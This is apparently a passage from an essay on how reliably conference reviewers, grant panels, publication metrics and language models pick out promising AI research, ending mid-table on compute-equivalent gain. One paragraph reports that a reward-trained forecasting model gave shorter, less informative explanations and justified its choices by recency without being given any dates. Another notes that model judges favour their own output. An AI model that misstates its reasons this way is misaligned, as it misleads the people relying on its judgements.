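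ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers can study scores across the whole range of submissions. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) compared review scores with citation rates for papers submitted to ICLR 2020. The correlation was 0.46 across all submissions, 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn ones. It was about zero among papers honoured with a short or long talk, but there were only 107 short talks and 48 long ones, so the study could easily have missed a modest correlation.

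Tran and colleagues think that much of the 0.46 correlation comes from publicity, since more people read a paper after a major conference accepts it. The formula supports this explanation, because if scores predicted impact with a correlation of 0.46, the correlation among rejected papers should have been around 0.35, but it was only 0.22. The reviewers' real skill is probably between 0.22 and 0.46, and this measures only how well they predict citations, which are a flawed measure of importance.

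Reputation also seems to have influenced decisions somewhat. When two papers had the same average score, area chairs were more likely to accept the one from a top-ten university, as if it had scored 0.15 points higher. Most of this advantage went to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell. Microsoft's papers had a disadvantage of half a point, which is harder to explain.

### Has reviewing become less reliable?

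The number of papers has grown so fast that many researchers suspect reviewing has got worse. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied the first scores that reviewers gave, before any discussion, for the conferences of 2023 to 2027. (Reviewers for ICLR 2027 posted their scores this autumn.)

Nobody can observe a paper's true quality, so Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a simple model to the scores. Each paper has a quality *s*, and each reviewer sees $x=s+e$, where *e* is a random error. If the errors vary *v* times as much as quality does, two reviews of the same paper have a correlation of

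$$\frac{1}{1+v}$$

The estimate of *v* rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepted the top 32% of papers by first-round score, using each year's noise, number of reviews and rating scale.

| ICLR | Reviewed papers (counted) | Correlation between two reviews (fitted by the model) | Papers in the top tenth that are rejected (simulated) | Accepted papers that fresh reviewers would accept again (simulated) |
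|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 13% | 56% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 15% | 54% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 16% | 54% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 17% | 52% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 25% | 47% |

In a simulation, a paper in the top tenth had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one in four chance in 2027. Nobody has identified the papers, and the final decisions for 2027 are not out yet.

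The fall in agreement also appears in the actual scores, without the model. The correlation between two reviews of a paper fell from 0.245 in 2023 to 0.193 in 2025, while the rating scale stayed the same. Papers had become harder to tell apart. Clear accepts fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were just above or below the acceptance threshold. Careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the reason, because reviewers of the same paper differed no more than before. Perhaps most of the many new submissions were mediocre, or perhaps reviewers became reluctant to give high marks, but the scores can't show which.

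The jump in 2027 happened because ICLR replaced its six-level scale with a four-level one and papers had about three reviews each instead of about four. In the simulation, 21% of papers then had an average score exactly at the cutoff, and the program broke those ties at random. The share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points that year, and extra noise accounted for only 0.7 of those points. This is fairly good news, because a conference can change its review form much more easily than it can find 10,000 better reviewers.

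Huang used a similar model on ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that a second committee would reverse 20–25% of decisions, with no clear trend. Huang also tested the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, where the actual disagreement was 26.6%. The method predicted 21.9%, or 25.7% after allowing for chance in the area chairs' decisions. But this test is not very demanding, because the method would also have passed if reviewers were about twice as noisy as Huang assumed.

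Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in final scores either, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. It is unclear whether first or final scores are the better guide. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked, mostly because reviewers with low scores raised them. The final scores are better if those reviewers had learned something, but the extra agreement is not evidence of better judgement if they were just conforming.

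The 2021 experiment suggests it was largely the latter. Discussion that corrected real mistakes should have moved the two NeurIPS committees towards the same answer, but the correlation between them barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 afterwards. The decline in first-round agreement is probably real and worth worrying about, although Arbuzov and colleagues have a reason to emphasise it because they are promoting their own reviewing system.

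Getting more reviews per paper seems to help very little. When Tran and colleagues simulated ICLR 2020 with five reviewers per paper instead of two, the chance that an accepted paper would be accepted again rose by only three percentage points, because area chairs still had different standards. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that going back to 3.9 reviews per paper in 2027 would take another 50 working years of experts' time and raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%.

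In all these models, quality means whatever reviewers tend to agree on. If every reviewer in 1995 had thought neural networks were a dead end, the models would count a brilliant neural network paper as bad and its rejection as a success. So they measure how consistently a field applies its current opinions, but can't show how often a whole field is wrong, which is the bigger danger for a new approach.

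### What authors know about their own papers

Authors know their own work better than any reviewer, but they have reasons to exaggerate its merits. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by University of Pennsylvania researchers tried to overcome this problem at ICML 2023. Right after the submission deadline, the team asked authors with several papers to rank them from best to worst, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers.

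The team then counted citations over 16 months for the 1,527 papers it could match reliably. The papers that authors had ranked highest among their own averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they had ranked lowest. Among rejected papers, the averages were 12.4 and 6.4. When the team instead ranked each author's rejected papers by the reviewers' final scores, the averages were nearly the same, at 10.0 for the highest-scored papers and 9.2 for the lowest-scored.

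Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. Chance alone could have accounted for 11 or 12 of the 22, because many authors had only a few papers to rank, and the 797 authors in this part of the study could have put as many as 797 of the 1,527 papers first. Reviewers did nearly as well by this measure, since 14 of the 22 had the highest initial review score among at least one author's submissions, and the difference of three papers could easily be luck.

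Authors ranked 77% of the highly cited papers first among their own submissions, but only about 2% of the papers they ranked first became highly cited. The typical top-ranked accepted paper had eight citations, and the typical lowest-ranked one had six. The authors' advantage came almost entirely from a few very successful papers. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but reviewers had scored it below the authors' other submissions.

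Authors could also have made their predictions come true by promoting their favourites. Su and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they excluded self-citations, and that authors had posted both kinds of paper online at about the same time. But authors may still have given more talks about their favourites or put their best students on the follow-up work.

Ranking limits boasting because authors can't give all their papers top marks, as they could if they scored each one separately. In 2023 authors also had little reason to lie, because the rankings did not affect which papers were accepted.

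Researchers would have a reason to rank their own work dishonestly if money depended on the ranking. If a funder gave extra credit to whatever a researcher ranked first, someone with one excellent proposal that would win anyway and one borderline proposal would do better to put the borderline one first. A researcher could also pad the list with weak ideas to make a favourite look better. Su and colleagues say that, under certain conditions, suitable rules make honest ranking an author's best strategy. ICML planned to use self-rankings in its decisions for the first time in 2026. That is a much harder test than an anonymous survey, though publication is worth less to most people than a large grant.

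Even honest rankings would not help a funder choose between researchers, because one person's worst idea can be better than another's best. People who submit only one paper also have nothing to rank, and about three-quarters of authors at ICML 2023 were in that position. A newcomer with a single strange idea would have nothing to rank either, yet this is just the sort of person a funder looking for new approaches wants to find.

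Reviewers gain almost nothing from being right. Srinivasan and Morgenstern suggest rewarding them with credits they could use to have their own papers reviewed. A reviewer would earn credits by correctly predicting a colleague's scores, and by giving scores that help a third reviewer make such predictions. They prove that honest, careful reviewing is the best strategy if everyone else reviews that way too. But this rewards reviewers for knowing what their colleagues think, which is the wrong thing to reward when most of the field wrongly dismisses an idea.

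### Do grant reviewers pick the right proposals?

Agha's 2015 study with Danielle Li of Harvard Business School is the most encouraging one on grant review. They followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. These figures account for the applicant's past publications, previous grants and university, so reviewers were doing more than rewarding famous names.

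In the same year, Michael Lauer and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result, which Wang (2026) reviews in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. They examined 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to see whether reviewers' scores could distinguish those that led to a paper in the top tenth by citations. When one grant that did was paired at random with one that didn't, the successful grant had the better score 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

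These two results can both be right. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to about 290 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44. Better scores did go with more citations, but that difference is tiny compared with the variation from other causes. The standard deviation across grants was 574, and one expert told Science News for *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that there was "a lot of scatter at every score". An agency with 130,000 grants benefits from a small advantage on each, but someone choosing between two proposals would hardly notice it.

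Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in Li and Agha's data with percentile scores of 20 or better and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly within this group. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the scores did pick out the top 2%, but there was almost no signal between 2% and 20%. The NIH usually sets its funding cutoff between 10% and 20%, so the scores give little help in choosing among applications near the cutoff. Even the success with the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations.

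All these studies cover only funded grants, whose scores are close together, so they have the same weakness as the citation study of accepted NIPS papers. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) identify two more problems in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. Officials don't choose at random when they fund a proposal with a worse score, and they often ask applicants to fix the faults that reviewers found. If a proposal with a bad score succeeds after such fixes, the reviewers look wrong even though their criticism helped. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the part of the NIH that runs peer review, so they had an interest in defending it, but the argument is sound.

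A US economic stimulus law provided a better test by giving the heart institute enough money to fund 165 proposals that would normally have missed the cut, alongside 458 that made it. Wang reports that the two groups had statistically indistinguishable citation impact per dollar. This doesn't prove they were equally good, because officials chose which proposals below the cut to fund. But it would be surprising if the reviewers had drawn the line in the right place.

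In Australia, researchers used the differences between individual reviewers' scores to simulate what other reviewers would have decided. Only 9% of the 2,705 applications won funding in every simulation, and 59% of the 620 that had actually won lost in some. In a Finnish study that Wang also cites, two randomly composed panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores agreed no better after discussion than their members' average scores had before.

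A grant agency's mistakes probably do more damage than a conference's. Authors can send a rejected paper to another conference a few months later. Tran and colleagues found that papers already online for more than three months, many of which had probably been rejected elsewhere, were more likely to be accepted at ICLR than new ones. But scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected grant proposals, along with the research behind them, according to an older estimate quoted by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*.

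### Are reviewers biased against new ideas?

A bias against novelty would hurt new approaches more than random mistakes do, because random mistakes affect every proposal equally and adding reviewers would not remove the bias. Boudreau and colleagues looked for such a bias in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of 150 short proposals, with all names removed.

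In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The effect was large, up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults, and argue that the pattern of scores doesn't fit rivalry, another possible explanation. People sometimes get the result backwards, including Wang, who cites the experiment as evidence that reviewers mark down work far from their own expertise.

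By contrast, the members of DARPA's neural network panels, who knew the field best, asked for far more money than the agency would give. But they were arguing for their whole field's budget, while the medical researchers were judging individual proposals by strangers. A funder might therefore expect specialists to be too generous towards their field as a whole and too hard on particular projects within it.

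Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower, by about as much as the penalty for closeness. This evidence is weaker because they could randomly assign reviewers to proposals but could not control how novel the proposals were. They say they can't rule out that the most novel proposals were worse on average.

Low scores for novel proposals can be fair on average and still be a mistake for a funder. Jian Wang and colleagues (2017) found that novel research has more variable results and produces more very big hits. If nine novel proposals in ten fail and the tenth changes a field, reviewers who mark all ten down will be right nine times, but the funder can lose more by rejecting the tenth than it saves by rejecting the other nine. Novel work also tends to be recognised late, so citations counted over a short period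 make cautious reviewers look more accurate than they are.

The evidence from journals is more reassuring. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that those combining earlier research in unusual ways were more likely to be accepted. Reviewers also disagreed no more about these manuscripts than about conventional ones. This measure of novelty can miss a paper that has a highly original idea but cites a conventional mix of earlier work. Still, the findings suggest that journals are not generally hostile to new ideas.

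The most likely explanation is that reviewers are more wary of unproven ideas than of new ones. Journal authors already have results, while grant applicants only have plans. According to Wang, a review of 105 studies concluded that the clearest effect of grant review was a bias against innovative work. Panels also give criticism more weight than praise, and an untried plan is easy to criticise. The transformer fits this explanation. Its reviewers were enthusiastic about a system that already translated better than its rivals, but they might have been much less generous to a proposal to build it.

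### Weeding out and picking winners

Reviewers are useful for a first cut. At the rates in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, their worst year, reviewers would accept 320 of 1,000 papers, including 75 of the best 100. Choosing 320 at random would keep only 32 of the best 100. A reader who ignored every rejected paper would therefore have 680 fewer to read but would miss 25 of the best 100. With the reviewing of 2023, the reader would miss 13.

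Picking out the best of the accepted papers is much harder. Only 23% of the 320 accepted papers are in the top tenth, and reviewers' scores are a poor guide to which ones. At ICLR 2020, the scores of papers chosen for talks had no visible relation to their citations, and in the NIH data, scores did little to separate better from worse grants between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. A panel can therefore be a real help to a funder that can support a third of all proposals, but one that can support only about a tenth, as is the case at many agencies, should expect to reject many proposals as good as those it funds.

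## Can publication data or AI systems pick out promising work?

A computer can count every paper in a field, while a reviewer judges only a handful, so publication counts might show a new approach gaining support before any review panel notices it. A language model can process far more past research than any expert can read, and might learn which kinds of idea tend to work. Funders could afford to try either method on thousands of candidates.

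### Topics that suddenly surge

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted the topics of 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Some of the biggest topics stayed marginal for years and then surged within one to three years. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had keywords that mentioned language models, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Diffusion models went from almost no papers before 2021 to about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning instead grew steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

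Khanbayov and Kurban then looked for early signs of a surge. They flag a topic when it meets four criteria. It must have first reached three papers a year within the past three years, and its annual count must have grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years. It must also appear at three or more of the five conferences and have between 5 and 300 papers a year, a range that excludes both stray keywords and established topics.

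They set these thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, then applied them to 223 topics as of 2022. A topic counted as surging if its yearly total at least tripled within the next three years.

| | Surged by 2025 | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| No alarm | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The alarm flagged 71 topics, of which 19 surged, a precision of 27% against a base rate of 13.5%. There were 30 surges in all, so its recall was 63%. A funder who gave $1 million to every flagged topic would have spent $71 million, or about $3.7 million for each surge backed. Picking 71 topics at random would have caught nine or ten surges, at about $7.4 million each. The alarm therefore halves the cost of backing a surge, which makes it worth having because it is so cheap to run. But it flags almost a third of all topics and still missed 11 surges.

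The test was probably easier than it looks. The five conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that kept its share of the field would have more than doubled. To triple by 2025, it needed to raise its share by only about a third. The test also relied partly on hindsight. Its thresholds came from the early years, but Khanbayov and Kurban chose what to measure after examining five past surges, and at least three of these (diffusion models, large language models and a way of representing 3D scenes) happened after 2021, in the years used for the test.

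A surge in papers can also occur without a breakthrough. One surge the alarm missed was in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which is a research question rather than an approach. Capsule networks inspired many follow-up papers after 2017 but still failed, and counting papers could not have revealed that the networks would not scale.

For 2025 the alarm flags 126 topics. They include world models, which went from 10 papers to 40 in a year, and state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer that includes S4, the design that interested Rush. If precision stays at 27%, about 34 of the 126 will surge, but a funder can't tell from the alarm which ones.

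### Why the alarm comes late

A topic can't reach five accepted papers at three conferences until several groups have had the idea or heard of it, run experiments, written them up and passed peer review. That usually takes a year or more, so the counts reflect researchers' earlier decisions about what to work on.

For example, an investor who waited for conference papers on reasoning models would have been late. The number of papers with the keyword "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, which Khanbayov and Kurban call the strongest signal in their 2025 data. But o1 had come out in September 2024, and its main rivals had followed by the end of February 2025.

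There were almost no papers on diffusion models to count until 2021, six years after Sohl-Dickstein's paper. A signal that year would have been too late for a funder choosing between diffusion and capsules in 2017, but it could still have helped a public agency decide where to train students, since the commercial image generators came in 2022. Including workshop papers, as Khanbayov and Kurban plan to do, should make the signal appear a little earlier, because new topics often appear at workshops first.

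Citations arrive later still. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used them to look for "catalysts", individual papers that changed the direction of later work, among 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The method follows random chains of citations through the network and learns two lists of numbers for each paper. One list, **p**, describes the paper's place among earlier work, and the other, **f**, its place among later work. The disruption score is

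$$\Delta=1-\frac{\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{|\mathbf{f}|\,|\mathbf{p}|}$$

The fraction equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A score near 0 therefore means the work after a paper resembles the work before it, and a score near 1 means the two have little in common.

Huang tested the score by pairing papers from the most cited 2% with other papers chosen at random. The highly cited paper had the higher disruption score 83% of the time, compared with 60% for the older disruption index. But the score and the test both use the same citations, so some agreement is almost guaranteed. The score also fails on an important paper by Yang Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. The paper put diffusion models on a common mathematical footing and won an ICLR award in 2021, but it scored lower than about three-quarters of the others. Huang explains that the measure underrates papers whose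 successors stay close to their predecessors.

A paper counts as a "topic initiator", one type of catalyst, if its topic's average share of ICLR papers in the three years after publication is at least double the average for the two years before. Huang reports that the topics of these papers grew 7.55 times as fast as those of comparison papers. But the definition requires fast growth, so some of this difference was guaranteed. The formula also uses only a paper's topic and year, so a routine follow-up counts as an initiator if it came out just as its topic began to grow quickly. In total, 22% of submissions count as at least one type of catalyst, far more than anyone would call breakthroughs.

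These measures may help to grade a judge's old decisions. They can't help with new ones, because they need years of later papers.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Predicting an experiment's result avoids waiting for the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, removed the results from their descriptions, and asked language models which method had won on more benchmarks. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper's experiments, so the comparison was usually fair. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method dated from after June 2024, the training data cutoff for the main model, GPT-4.1. They asked each question twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times.

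Without special training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, and its accuracy rose to 77%.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 difficult pairs of ideas about language models. Five experts judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority view was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance even though they worked in the right field. The best expert on each topic, who could be identified only afterwards, reached 60%. The AI system was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4%, but with so few pairs, its lead of seven over the experts' majority view could easily be luck.

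Authors seldom publish a new method that loses, so a model could score well partly by guessing which of the two methods they were proposing. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly changed when the older idea won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea. On average, accuracy was 81% where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one, so the system seems to use some shortcuts without depending on them.

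Unpublished ideas make a better test. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 new ideas for prompting language models, about half of which came from an AI system. After leaving out ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs, each with a new idea and its baseline. The prediction system correctly picked which would perform better in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from proof.

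The training doesn't need a large model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public rankings of methods on language benchmarks and trained models with 8 billion weights. The best small model got 77.1% right, while the much larger GPT-5, without this training, got 61.1%. Random guessing would score 25%, because this test also required a model to choose correctly with each pair shown in both orders.

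That 77.1% does not really measure forecasting, however. Mule and colleagues split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the model had already learned from other papers of the same years. On 705 newer pairs from fields outside language research, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. The best of their other versions reached 49.1%. Some of the drop may be because the new pairs were harder, since GPT-5 did worse on them too, but most of the small model's advantage disappeared.

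Worryingly, when Mule and colleagues rewarded one version for correct predictions, its explanations also became shorter and less informative over time. They included the claim that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. Preferring recent ideas often works for predicting benchmark results, because newer methods tend to be better, but it does not help much in choosing among ideas that are all new.

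A deeper problem with using such a system to find new approaches is that it predicts which idea will perform best now, on existing benchmarks. On that measure, GANs were the correct choice over diffusion models in 2015, and support vector machines were often the correct choice over neural networks in the late 1990s. Even a system with perfect predictions would have led a funder in these cases to back the approach that later lost.

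### How big will the improvement be?

Someone looking for breakthroughs needs to know not only which idea is better but how much better it will be. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether five current models could predict this. They had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old machine learning contests, such as identifying dog breeds, predicting taxi fares and cleaning up scanned documents. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score, and half were plausible ideas that the proposing model predicted would worsen it. They ran every change and got usable results for 269.

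Each of the five models predicted a program's new score from the program, its current score, the idea and the exact code change. Bansal and colleagues measured score changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on each task. R² is the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common, where 1 would be perfect.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Average predicted change for each 1σ of actual change | Average actual change for each 1σ of predicted change |
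|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61σ | 0.8σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57σ | 0.7σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56σ | 0.7σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25σ | 0.7σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21σ | 0.6σ |

The best model, Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in results, which is useful to a laboratory that has more ideas than it has computing power to test. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the model's top-ranked idea should on average bring 70% of the gain of the best idea available, with both gains measured from the average idea. Even a perfect predictor might not explain all of the variation, because the researchers ran each idea only once and some of the variation is chance.

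Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on the task of recognising toxic comments but only 0.39 on the dog breed task. On the dog breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights in one part of the program, intending to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1σ.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change actually improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. It is tempting to conclude that the models are too timid and that a funder should simply scale their predictions up. The last column, which follows from Bansal and colleagues' figures, shows why this would be a mistake. The two slopes for each model multiply to give R²:

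$$b_{\text{predicted on actual}}\times b_{\text{actual on predicted}}=R^2$$

For Opus 5.5, the second slope is 0.49 divided by 0.61, or 0.8, so when it predicted an improvement of 2σ, the average result was about 1.6σ. Its predictions were too low for the ideas that turned out best and too high for the ideas it rated highest. Both errors occur because the model can't identify which promising ideas will be exceptional. Multiplying every prediction by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged.

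This does little harm to someone collecting small improvements, because missing a few leaves plenty of others. It matters much more to someone looking for breakthroughs, because nearly all of the value may come from one exceptional idea. Suppose a funder backs only ideas for which Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of at least 2σ. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the funder would approve only about one in ten ideas whose true gain is exactly 2σ. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also let in many ordinary ideas.

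These were also small changes to programs that already worked. The instructions were to make one change at a time, and each run had to finish within 15 minutes. A typical idea was to add the distance to each New York airport as an input to a program that predicts taxi fares. Nobody proposed anything like replacing recurrent networks with attention, and none of the tasks involved training a large language model. A new approach has fewer similar experiments to learn from, so predictions about it would probably be worse.

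### AI reviewers and fashion

Most AI reviewing systems learn to imitate human reviewers, and so they pick up human mistakes. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, tried to avoid this by training a model on later citations. The model first learned from 16,861 papers and their reviews. Then, through reinforcement learning, it practised giving accepted papers a rating *r* from 1 to 10 and received the reward

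$$R=10-1.8\,\left|\,r-\min\!\left(10,\frac{c}{5}\right)\right|+\text{bonus}$$

where *c* is the number of citations and the bonus is 4 points for a rating of at least 7 on a paper with more than 150 citations. A paper with 200 citations has a target rating of 10. Rating it 8 earns 10.4 points, while rating it 5 earns only 1.

Rasool and colleagues tested the model on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. Its ratings correlated with citations at 0.61. The study's more prominent figure, 0.78, comes from the 1,000 most cited of these papers, a group that no editor could pick out in advance. On 218 papers that first became public after June 2024, the correlation was 0.65 for the model and 0.39 for human reviewers. The model's advantage is substantial, although the newest papers had had little time to be cited.

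The system was much less successful at flagging the most important papers. It gave a rating of 7 or more to about 20 (9.5%) of the 211 most cited papers among the 2,365, while human reviewers had given such a rating to about three. The reward also sets the same target for every paper with 50 or more citations, and the bonus does not distinguish between papers with more than 150, so training does not reward the system for distinguishing the transformer paper from a moderately popular one.

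The model may also have learned little about research quality. When Rasool and colleagues removed the main text of the papers, the correlation changed by less than 0.04. Simple statistical programs using the title, abstract, topic, year, venue and author details reached 0.53 on the 1,000 most cited papers, slightly better than human reviewers at 0.49. A paper collects citations partly because many other people go on to work on the same topic, so anyone who knows which topics grew can predict some of those citations without judging the experiments.

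An AI reviewer trained on citations can learn what is fashionable. One trained on citations from the late 1990s and early 2000s would probably have learned that support vector machines were promising and neural networks were not. ReviewGuard's advantage remained when Rasool and colleagues compared papers within the same research area, so topic does not fully explain it. But they warn that authors could rewrite titles and abstracts to raise their scores, and that low scores could make papers less visible and so reduce their citations. They recommend it only as an optional signal for editors. The danger is greater for a funder, because a rejected grant can stop the research altogether.

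Language models without this training have done worse. Huang asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to rate how disruptive each ICLR submission would be from its title and abstract. When one of the most cited 2% was paired with another paper, the model rated the highly cited one higher only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) tested five ways of scoring papers with the same model. On 126 papers from ICLR 2025, human scores correlated with citations at 0.57, compared with 0.38 for the best AI method. Four of the five methods could not reliably rank the accepted papers.

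In the one exception, the model scored five papers together, and its scores still predicted citations after Huang and Zhou accounted for the human scores. This suggests that the model's scores reflected something the reviewers had missed. That result needs repeating on more papers, and all of these figures come from models far behind today's best. Newer models might do much better, but old papers are a poor test because a stronger model's training data may include information about their success.

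One fairer test would be to train a language model only on text from before 2015 and ask it to rank the machine learning papers published in 2015. Those papers include the first diffusion paper and thousands that few people remember. Rasool and colleagues leave a test with a historical cutoff to future work. A single year contains very few breakthroughs, so a convincing result would need many such tests with different cutoff dates.

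### Judging open-ended research

Predicting a benchmark score is a narrow task. Funders also have to decide which questions are worth asking and which results are important. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average when staff graded them by the same standards as people.

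A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a model can do very well on benchmarks and still fall short on real work. Epoch's tasks also include graphic design, so this is only indirect evidence about how well a model would judge new approaches.

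A language model may also favour its own work. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models used as judges rated their own output higher, though part of the effect disappeared once researchers accounted for the quality of the answers and of the judge. In their own test, the models' predictions were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for those of other models. This may be because the models had to predict a number that an experiment would soon check, whereas judging a research plan is much more subjective. A funder who uses a language model to compare whole proposals therefore still risks favouring those written by a language model.

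## Which experiments show that a new method is a real advance?

As well as using reviewers and prediction systems to estimate how a new method would compare with the old one, a funder can pay someone to test the two side by side. A fair test should settle which is better, but many published comparisons are unfair, usually unintentionally. These can do more harm than a wrong prediction because people trust experiments more.

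### How a reported gain can be false

Suppose researchers report that their new method makes 10% fewer mistakes than the baseline, the existing method they compare it with. The number may be correct even if the method is not a real advance.

A common reason a new method looks better than it is is that the baseline, the existing method it is compared with, was badly tuned. Every training method has settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Researchers often spend weeks finding good settings for their own method and copy the baseline's settings from an old paper. Others use the same settings for both, which is unfair because the best settings for one method can work badly for another. The remedy is to make the same number of attempts at finding good settings for each method. Repeating the final runs from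 several random starting points also helps, since a single run can do well by chance.

A new method may also win because it used more computation. A network that trains for longer will usually beat one that stops early, and several networks together will usually beat one. Even AlexNet got roughly three points of its 11-point lead at ImageNet from using seven networks instead of one. To rule this out, researchers should give both methods the same data and the same total computation. Giving them the same number of weights is not enough, because one network may use each weight many more times than the other.

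A high test score may not show a real advance, because test questions can end up in the training data, or researchers can try hundreds of versions and report whichever scored best on the test. A fresh test, which nobody uses until the method is finished, exposes both problems. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) fixed all their settings and analysis rules before they opened the test set, then tested each model once.

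Finally, new systems tend to differ from old ones in several ways at once, and the paper's title usually credits the most interesting change, which may not be the one that produced the gain. An ablation removes or replaces one part, retrains the system and measures how much worse it gets. If removing the part credited in the title makes little difference, the gain came from something else. A company that only wants a better product may not care which part helped, but a funder should, because the next grant will pay somebody to develop a particular idea.

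### Scaling curves and compute-equivalent gain

A comparison can pass all these checks and still mislead if it covers only one size of model. A scaling curve, which plots a method's error against the compute used to train it, shows more. Some error never goes away, because nobody could predict every next word of a text, so researchers often subtract that part and plot the rest, called the reducible error. If both axes go up in powers of ten, the result is often close to a straight line.

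With one such line for each method, we can compare the methods by compute, which is easier to price than error. The compute-equivalent gain *f(C)* is the number for which the new method, trained with compute *C/f(C)*, matches the old method trained with *C*. If *f(C)* is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute to match the old one. If it is below 1, the new method needs more compute than the old one.

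Here is an invented example, with compute in arbitrary units:

$$E_{\text{old}}=2\,C^{-0.10}\qquad\qquad E_{\text{new}}=2.4\,C^{-0.13}$$

The new method has a higher error at one unit of compute (2.4 against 2), but its error falls faster as compute $C$ increases (with an exponent of 0.13 against 0.10). The two methods have equal error where $C^{0.03}=1.2$, at about 440 units of compute, and the new method is better beyond that.

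| Compute | Old method's error | New method's error | Compute the old method needs to match the new one |
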